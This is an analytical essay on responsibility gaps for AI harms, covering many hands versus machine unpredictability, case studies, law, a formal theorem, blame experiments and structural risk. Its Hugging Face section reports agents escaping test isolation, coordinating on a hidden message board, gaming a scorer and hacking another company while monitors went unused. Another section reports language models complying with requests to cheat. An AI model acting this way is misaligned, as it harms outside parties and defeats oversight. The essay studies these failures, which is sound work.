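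Suppose the harbour authority replaces the thousand bridge editors with a thousand copies of one AI agent, each in charge of one pause. One operator tells them all to keep the bridge efficient, and she can stop them at any time. Every agent shortens its pause by a hundredth of a second, and the old man falls. The harm still has a thousand small causes, but the operator cannot say, as the editors could, that her contribution made no difference, because no pause would have changed without her instruction. Nor can she say that the other 999 edits were somebody else's business. Her only remaining excuse is the van engineer's, that she could not have foreseen what the machines would do.

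Copies of one model tend to behave alike, which weakens even that excuse. If a thousand people each decide independently whether to trim a pause, with an even chance of doing so, about 500 will trim. The chance that 601 or more will, enough to make the old man fall, is less than one in a billion. If a thousand copies all make the same choice, again with an even chance of trimming, the chance that he falls is one half. Real copies behave somewhere between these extremes. An operator who knows this should check the total wait, even if she would have had no reason to worry about a thousand people deciding independently.

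If a thousand separate firms each ran one of the agents, the case would again be a many-hands problem. A single company that runs them all may have the same problem internally if many employees share the work. But its managers can assign someone to oversee the whole system, and the company may itself be a group agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking skill, OpenAI agents escaped from an environment that the company had meant to isolate from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over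 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were worried about a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

The agents organised themselves much as people might. One agent handed out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. If 700 people had done this, investigators would have had to work out who led, who followed and who knew what.

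But one company launched all the agents. If a single, very capable agent had done everything the 700 did, the same people would have started the tests, chosen the safeguards and handled the warnings, so the question of which people were responsible would have been the same. The number of agents matters because they became more capable and harder to predict by pooling their discoveries, and because nobody could easily read 70,000 messages. A large number of agents can therefore widen an autonomy gap without creating a many-hands gap.

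#### What people at OpenAI knew

Knowledge was also divided among OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff traced it to agents using the board and decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

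These people had different duties. The people running the tests had to contain the agents, the on-call staff had to judge whether an alarm justified stopping, and the leaders of the response had to find out what had caused the outage. Someone also had to decide which activities to monitor. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

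OpenAI's post does not name the employees involved or explain why the observations from May did not reach the leaders in July. The company has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes it harder for an employee to say that stopping was somebody else's decision.

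OpenAI's own wording leaves room for dispute about blame. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, the company writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it published the same day, it writes that they "should have". "Could" concerns only what was possible, which bears on the control condition, whereas by writing "should" the company admits that it fell short of what it ought to have done.

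The outside investigation cannot settle this. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective the company's safeguards and internal investigation were. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The best independent evidence is therefore about the machines, and most of the evidence about the people comes from OpenAI, which employs them.

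#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably".

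These two claims are consistent, because California has to show only that OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm, not that it could foresee which company the agents would attack or when. The published facts give California a good deal of support. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and asked them to find security weaknesses. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the break-in. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. AI developers have known for at least a decade that a system may cheat to get a reward, and an internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. It is less clear that staff should have expected a coordinated attack on another company.

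The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. At least in its introduction, it does not say when each loss occurred, which matters because only losses before July could have been a warning about that month's events.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta did disclose that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's reply may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a poor argument that the attack was unforeseeable, because the more widely the industry had recognised the problem before July, the more reason OpenAI had to prepare for it.

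The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in its August post that its own alert on 19 July started an investigation, which uncovered the link the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects the idea that people can "pass off the blame to machines", Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Bonta blames OpenAI as a whole. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and a hundred unnamed "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state objects to. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according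 to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). A court could grant all of this without deciding whether any particular employee was to blame.

#### Applying the substitution test

The test gives the same result for the break-in as for the three swimming pools. One careful person who knew everything the different teams knew and had the power to stop the evaluations would probably have stopped them, or at least switched on the monitoring. And if the agents had been predictable, following readable instructions to leave the test environment and attack another company, somebody responsible for launching them would have noticed. Any gap therefore depends on both the agents' unpredictability and the division of knowledge among the staff.

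But there may be no gap. Neither an unpredictable machine nor a large staff excuses carelessness, and the decision to let the evaluation continue in June may have been careless. That depends on what the on-call staff knew and what their instructions were. A gap is even less likely at the level of the company. If OpenAI is a group agent, it had all the relevant information somewhere in its organisation and could have had someone put it together. A partial gap might remain among the employees if each made only a small and understandable mistake.

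### The strike on the school in Minab

In the break-in, hundreds of machines acted for one company. The situation may have been nearly the reverse in Minab, Iran, where a strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026 killed about 120 children at a school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

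The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know what the software contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

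A military strike normally depends on people who gather intelligence, update target lists, build and run the software, review the targets, give the order and carry it out. At 1,000 targets a day, a single reviewer would have less than 90 seconds for each. Sharing the work among many reviewers gives each target more time, but a warning can then reach someone other than the person making the decision.

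If the reports are right, the test points towards many hands. One careful person who had seen the warnings and knew that the intelligence was out of date would not have approved the strike. Replacing the AI with a simple database that showed the same old information to the same divided group of people would have changed little. "Over-reliance on AI" describes what people did, not a fault in the machine. An officer who approves a target without the required check is careless whether the recommendation comes from a learning system or a card index.

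If the investigation found instead that the software had misread good intelligence in a way nobody could have expected, the machine's unpredictability would be part of the explanation. The reported warnings also raise a simpler possibility, that somebody received them, understood them and had the authority to stop the strike. That person would be to blame, and what looked like a responsibility gap would be a gap in the evidence, as with much of the Horizon scandal.

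### Roles in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers often deal with the problem of many hands by giving each participant a defined role. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among providers of AI models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use the systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly relies on three assumptions: that people can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be divided among clearly separated human roles. An agent's unpredictability threatens the first two assumptions. The third fails when the people who shape the agent's behaviour do not fit the roles.

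Some contributors, such as the companies that supply an agent's tools, have no obvious place among the three roles. Suppose the insurer's agent gets dates from an outside calendar service, and the service starts writing the day before the month. The agent misreads the dates and cancels policies that have not expired. The calendar company did not provide the model or the agent, did not deploy the agent, and may not even know that it exists.

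The Act relies heavily on providers to disclose information to others. Gardhouse and colleagues think this does not adequately address fragmented responsibility, and that agents widen existing differences in what the companies know. Disclosure is useful when one company knows about a danger and another could remove it. In the calendar case, no company knew that the order of day and month could matter to anyone's insurance, so none could have disclosed it.

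Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may not qualify. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Enforcement is divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and agents make it less clear which of them should act.

The break-in at Hugging Face may also expose a legal gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI did not intend to release this internal research model, whereas the Act mainly covers models and systems that companies put on the European market or whose outputs people use there. Such a gap could exist even if everybody agreed on who was morally responsible.

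### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that full responsibility is sometimes impossible to assign when people and AI agents work together. They represent responsibility for a type of outcome as shares, which may go to people or to AI systems, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome can have a share.
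2. Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can be greater than the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies where influence runs in a loop that includes at least one person and at least one AI system. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic model passes results to a model that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model.

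Each AI system gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how much the system acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The system's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores. Let *a* be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI systems in such loops, and let *n* be the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop.

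Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − *a*, so the *n* members' shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). The fourth axiom requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, because *n*(1 − *a*) is then less than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold 1 − 1/*n* the accountability horizon.

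For the hospital, the compound autonomy of the two models is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so *a* is 0.175. This is below the threshold for a loop of three, about 0.667, so there is no problem under the theorem. In a second example, about financial trading, *a* is 0.621, which is also below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga then raise the trading agents' autonomy until *a* reaches 0.7. Each of the three members can now have at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves a tenth unassigned. Their simulations of 3,000 randomly generated groups confirm only that the model behaves as the mathematics implies. Nobody has yet measured the autonomy scores of real systems in this way.

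The theorem is about groups, but its result comes from unpredictability. The proof uses the first, second and fourth axioms, and the foreseeability bound causes the shortage. Adding members reduces the shortage, as in the figures for *a* = 0.7.

| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold for *a* | Upper limit on total responsibility when *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
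| 10 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The threshold is lowest for one person and one machine, a case with no many-hands problem. The worry about many hands appears in the third axiom instead. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of 100 agents with a share of 0.01 each. These shares add up to 1 and satisfy the other axioms, but they violate the third if the minimum share is above 0.01. This is a many-hands gap, and the proof of the theorem does not depend on it.

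The theorem also counts machines as contributors. In the hospital loop, the physician can have at most 1 − 0.175 = 0.825 of the responsibility for an outcome that depends only on the loop. The other two members, both software, must therefore share at least 0.175. If software cannot be responsible, nobody holds that share, even though the hospital is far below the threshold. On the standard view of AI systems, a loop with one person in it would have a responsibility gap whenever *a* was above zero.

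The second axiom makes that conclusion hard to accept. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody on the way home, and does kill a pedestrian. The axiom limits the driver's share to 0.001. The pedestrian also affected the outcome by going for a walk, but his foresight was no better. Their shares cannot add up to anywhere near 1, although the case involves no AI and has an obvious culprit. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this problem below their threshold by requiring the contributors' foresight to add up to at least 1, but for rare accidents it often does not.

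Independent beliefs also probably limit foresight less than the proof requires. If an agent deletes a needed file in 95 out of 100 runs, its supervisor can expect a deletion without knowing anything about its reasoning. The second axiom also leaves out whether a risk was worth taking, which mattered for the fleet of vans. Under this axiom, a company that knowingly accepted a 5% chance of a break-in could have at most 5% of the responsibility for one, however good or bad its reason for accepting the risk.

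## What experiments show about blame and conduct under each mechanism

Tibebu and Shemtaga assign responsibility by formula, while economists and psychologists have studied how people behave when they can cause harm as part of a group or through a machine, and whom people blame afterwards. Surveys can measure the strong intuitions that are part of a responsibility gap on Da Silva's definition. Experiments can also show whether groups and machines make people behave worse, which matters even if somebody is always to blame. They cannot settle who is responsible, because most people could be wrong about that.

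### Deciding alone, with a person or with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) tested 399 people in Jena, Germany, most of them students. Someone deciding alone could either take €12 and leave another participant €2, or choose €10 each. In a second version, two people decided. If both chose the unequal split, they each got €12 and a third person got €2; otherwise all three got €10. In a third version, a computer chose on behalf of the second decider, who still collected the money. The computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in the earlier human pairs, and the participants knew this.

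Before they learned the outcome, the deciders rated their own responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone gave ratings 14 points higher than those who decided with another person (confidence interval 8 to 20). People paired with a computer gave ratings 2 points lower than people paired with a person, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval (9 points lower to 4 points higher) makes a large difference unlikely. Guilt hardly varied. Selfish choices were least common among people deciding alone and most common in human pairs, but with only about 60 active deciders in each version, these differences were not statistically significant.

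So a computer partner reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as a human partner did, even though a computer cannot share the blame. The result needs replication, since an earlier conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility. It is also weak evidence about whether the deciders were actually less responsible. Either could have guaranteed an equal split by choosing it, so neither could claim, as the bridge editors could, that acting differently would have changed nothing.

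Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately made the computer as predictable as a human partner and left unpredictable machines to later research, so the computer version does not test the autonomy gap.

### When refusing would probably change nothing

In the Jena game one person could always prevent the unfair outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which any one person could cause the harm and nobody could prevent it alone. They offered 252 people in Bonn €10 each to have mice gassed, after showing them a video of how the mice would die. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.) Of the 124 people who each decided about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and all eight of a group's mice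 died if even one member took the money. Of these participants, 58.6% took it, including at least one in every group, so all the groups' mice died.

Under Kagan's method of calculating expected harm, a refusal in the groups saved only about 0.016 mice on average, compared with one mouse for somebody deciding individually. A refusal saved eight mice if all seven other members also refused, and none otherwise. Since 41.4% refused, the chance that all seven others would do so was about 0.414^7, or 0.2%, and 0.002 × 8 = 0.016.

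The participants did not know this, and most greatly overestimated the chance that all the others would refuse. About half put it above 10%, so by their own estimate refusing would save more than 0.8 mice on average. A quarter put it above 35%, which implies more than 2.8 mice. Anyone in that quarter who took the money had less excuse than a person who killed a single mouse. In general, though, people were more likely to take the money the less they thought refusing would matter. Of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference, 17.9% still refused the money.

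Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people deciding individually, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of 120 people in groups, where one selfish member was enough to cancel the whole group's donation. When the groups played again after hearing the result, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Selfish participants' estimates of the chance that generosity would matter were similar to those of 87 onlookers with nothing at stake, which suggests that the participants had not simply persuaded themselves it was futile.

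Another 240 people made the charity choice one after another, knowing what the people before them had done. About 32% took the money while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% once somebody had cancelled it. Those who took the money after the cancellation had a good excuse, since the children had already lost the donation. People who decided simultaneously could only guess that somebody else would cancel it, and many acted on that guess.

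Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval applied this idea to machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), an online experiment in which 127 people each made 30 choices about how to divide money with a partner. One of these choices, picked at random, was actually paid out. An algorithm trained on such choices then made a 31st choice, which was worth the same amount. Depending on the version, a person's own choices made up all, half or 1% of the training data. People who supplied half or 1% chose more selfishly than people who supplied all of it.

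A person who supplies less of the data also has less influence over her own later payment, which might have explained the selfishness. To check, Klockmann and colleagues had some people each train, alone, an algorithm that would decide only for a pair of strangers. These people behaved much like those who trained an algorithm for themselves, so losing influence over one's own payment does not seem to explain the selfishness. Because the algorithm was of the same kind throughout, this is good evidence about dispersion in particular. Dispersion could not fully excuse the extra selfishness, because the trainers still had complete control over the 30 choices, any of which could directly cost their partner money.

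### Telling a machine to cheat

People can also behave worse when they act through a machine and nobody shares the decision. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent per dot reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

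Some participants had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", and about 75% of them were honest. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from: one accurate, one with some exaggeration and one consisting entirely of sixes. About 50% were honest. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% were honest. A choice among three datasets is not strictly comparable with a seven-setting dial, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead. They also ran a second study, in which 801 people could either report the rolls themselves or use the machine. About half chose the machine, and the results were very similar.

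Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. The machine was not hard to predict, although this may look like an autonomy gap because the machine fills in the details. When they showed the three datasets to a separate group, the most common guess about how the trained machine would behave was correct each time. Under Königs's constraint, somebody who turns the dial to profit and expects false reports has no excuse. Even the rule-writers cheated more than people who reported for themselves, although their machine did exactly what they had written. The researchers had not expected this difference, and unpredictability cannot explain it.

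In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not ask the machines to cheat significantly more often than the humans. Across this die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The human refusals show a benefit of many hands, because each person in a chain of command might refuse, although each may also dilute the responsibility of the others.

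In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants each had $10 to divide with a stranger. Around 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although they did not need to and it made the experiment take much longer. They gave significantly less than the other participants, but they may have been less generous to begin with.

### Whom people blame

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment based on Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and half that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. They rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

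People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan. The general received more of the blame when the pilot was an AI, by a similar amount in all three countries (between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations), although people still held him less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. This increase contradicts Kneer and Christen's statement at one point that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved.

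The average of the two ratings did not differ detectably between the human and the AI pilot, and Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher's retribution gap. People seem to want somebody to answer for the killing in either case. If the AI cannot be responsible, some of the responsibility they assign has no proper bearer. But two separate ratings do not measure how much blame people want in total. The participants also had no programmer or manufacturer to rate, and the story did not establish that everyone had taken care. Some may have blamed the general because they assumed he had sent out a weapon nobody had properly tested.

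In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) showed people in the United States real cases of defendants seeking bail in Florida and measured several senses of responsibility separately. In one study, 200 participants rated human and AI advisers to a judge, and in another, 194 rated human and AI decision-makers. Participants gave humans more responsibility than AI for the task and for overseeing it, but blamed the two to a similar degree. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of any sense of responsibility for both humans and AI, which makes that similarity less striking.

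Participants gave their highest ratings to the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision, and they demanded this of the AI almost as much as of the human. A program that prints its reasons might satisfy them, but that would not make it answerable to anyone, and participants were not asked who should answer for the program. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports that people see even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its user, while also regarding it strongly as a tool, so people who blame a machine are not necessarily mistaking it for a person.

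Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose treating blame for harm caused by AI as a clue to what went wrong. They sort complaints about AI into three types, drawing on earlier research that includes a 2025 article by McManus, Mesick and Rutchick on how people distribute blame among several parties. Complaints that people do not understand the system point to poor explanations, complaints that it took a decision out of their hands point to a lack of human oversight, and complaints that it did something unacceptable point to a breach of shared norms.

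Their main example is a 2023 lawsuit by families of deceased patients against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny care despite knowing that 90% of the denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If the allegation is true, there is no responsibility gap of either kind, however angry the families are with the algorithm, because the company knew about the errors and could have stopped using it. Complaints of this sort would also be a poor guide to the problem of many hands. The old man on the bridge might well complain that he did not understand the program, but he would not learn from a clearer explanation who should have added up the pauses.

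### Varying both at once

None of these experiments varies both the number of people and the predictability of the machine. Klockmann and colleagues come closest to isolating dispersion, because they changed each person's share of the training data and kept the type of algorithm the same. Kneer and Christen kept the number of parties at two, but replacing a human pilot with an AI changes much more than predictability, since it also removes a moral agent whom people could have blamed.

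A cleaner experiment would give participants four versions of one accident, varying whether one person or a thousand set up the machine and whether it followed readable instructions or learned rules that nobody could read. Participants would rate each person's blame and, separately, how much blame the accident warrants overall. If people excuse others for both reasons the van and the bridge illustrate, they should assign a lot of blame only in the version with one person and readable instructions. If they care only about how many people were involved, they should blame a lone engineer equally whether or not she could have read the rules her machine followed.

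## How confusing the two misleads debates about structural AI risk

Structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. People may be to blame for the resulting harm even if nobody acted maliciously and no machine broke, because they can respond to bad incentives knowingly and with full control over what they do. Whether they have an excuse depends on whether the machine surprised them, or whether their own part was too small to matter. People who debate structural risk often confuse these two questions or skip them.

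### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to AI policy. At the time, most analysts divided the risks into misuse, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics, and accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment.

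They also wanted people to look at earlier causes. One of their examples is a disputed theory about the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains did what their builders intended. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helps states find one another's hidden missiles, a government that fears losing its own may escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI takes part in the fighting.

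Individuals may still be culpable for structural harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that AI could harm society even without accidents or obvious misuse, but they add that such harms can also involve malice. They say that pressure can push even well-intentioned and competent people into risky choices, but this doesn't show that any particular person was well-intentioned or competent. They object only to policy that stops at punishing culpable individuals.

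They do argue that, in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. This is a point about prevention, though it can sound like an excuse. Suppose ten skiers cross a slope they know is unstable and bring it down on the village below, when any one of them would have been enough to do so. Keeping one skier at home would not have saved the village, but all ten may still be to blame.

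### How "structural" came to suggest that nobody is at fault

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Krueger (2023) argued that most existential risk from AI is structural and that many people would be to blame for a catastrophe. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently. In his view, calling the result an accident would absolve them by implying that nobody could have foreseen it. The term "misuse" would imply that a villain wanted it to happen, whereas he thinks most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of disaster for a large personal gain.

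Much of the discussion below the post was about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time, such as a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. An early paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), supports his point. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and poor design is often somebody's fault. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, warned against replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless at work might conclude that the warning is not about them.

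Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the word "structural" can also seem to absolve people. Shah wrote that "accident" sounds more like an accusation when a product fails, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point but worried that without structural language, people would think developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

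Two years later, both ideas appeared in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored. The paper defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. An overview figure describes them as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". The ten skiers fit the definition in the text, but every one of them is at fault. The figure's wording could mean either that nobody is at fault or that several people are.

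*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, contains a similar ambiguity. Its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers AI with so many creators that no one is "uniquely accountable" for it. That description would fit a disaster for which five companies are all accountable, and also one involving a thousand companies, none of which is accountable.

Experts do not seem to think responsibility disappears when many parties are involved. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible various parties are for 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, their median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was "highly" or "primarily" responsible. The ratings appear to concern who should deal with the risks, so they are weak evidence about blame. But a developer who neglects such a duty may well be to blame later.

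### Structure as a perspective

Some of the confusion comes from treating structural risks as a separate category. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue that structure is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk. It involves asking what incentives made people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. Both accidents and misuse can have such causes. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, although people can ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives were better. Krueger recommends this post as a primer just after writing that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

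If structure is a perspective, calling a harm structural leaves open who is to blame. In the comments on the post, a co-author adds that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. Another comment suggests borrowing a scale from the law. It runs down from intent to a known side effect, a known chance of harm (recklessness), a chance the person should have known about (negligence) and finally an accident the person could not have been expected to foresee. Incentives do not appear on this scale, so a harm with structural causes can fall anywhere on it.

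The scale is a better guide to blame than a division into accidents, misuse and structure, but it measures only what people intended and knew. The engineer of the delivery van and the editors of the bridge program might all rank lowest on it, even though the editors could together have discovered the danger and the engineer could not. The scale also does not account for people who know about a harm but contribute almost nothing to it.

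Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper revised in 2025, develops Clarke's approach and divides structural risks into three classes:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing norms and incentives that make AI more dangerous. For example, programmers' custom of publishing their work can put powerful models into the hands of people who remove the safeguards.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** are effects of AI on society that lead to further harm. Kilian's examples include social media algorithms that push people towards more extreme views.
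- **Deleterious feedback loops** arise when such causes reinforce one another. Companies release systems early to stay ahead, governments invest more in AI for national security, and the competition between companies intensifies.

Kilian admits that deciding where a loop begins is a chicken-and-egg problem. The classes differ in how the causes of a risk are arranged, so any of them can include risks that people are to blame for.

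Kilian also writes that structural risk arises from "inherently unpredictable interactions" between AI and society. Here a whole society that contains AI is unpredictable, not necessarily any machine in it, although the wording makes the problem sound like an autonomy gap. In the same paper, Kilian describes AI systems as deterministic and predictable if their inputs stay much the same. Some structural risks are also easy to foresee, including Kilian's example of companies that cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors.

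### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies are each developing an AI system to plan lorry routes. Both know that the fastest routes run along village streets, where heavy lorries will crack the old gas mains and people will get hurt. Each company can spend a year testing the streets and barring lorries from the weak ones, or it can release its system sooner without the tests. The lorries using just one company's system are enough to crack the mains. The table gives each company's profit in millions, with Company A's first.

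| | Company B tests | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | 3 and 3; nobody hurt | 0 and 5; villagers hurt |
| Company A rushes | 5 and 0; villagers hurt | 1 and 1; villagers hurt |

Company A earns more by rushing, whatever Company B does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if B tests, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true for B. If both companies care only about profit, both rush and each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a clear case of structural risk, because once both companies rush, changing one company's decision would not protect the villagers.

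There is no autonomy gap, because the systems find the fastest routes exactly as their designers intended. There is no many-hands gap between the companies either, because each knew the danger and made one large decision that was enough to cause the harm. Company A can say that B would have cracked the mains anyway, but that excuse is as weak as that of a guard who shoots a prisoner before another guard can. The substitution test is for harms for which nobody seems to be to blame, so it doesn't apply to these two companies, even though a single careful owner of both would have tested, which might look like the result for the bridge.

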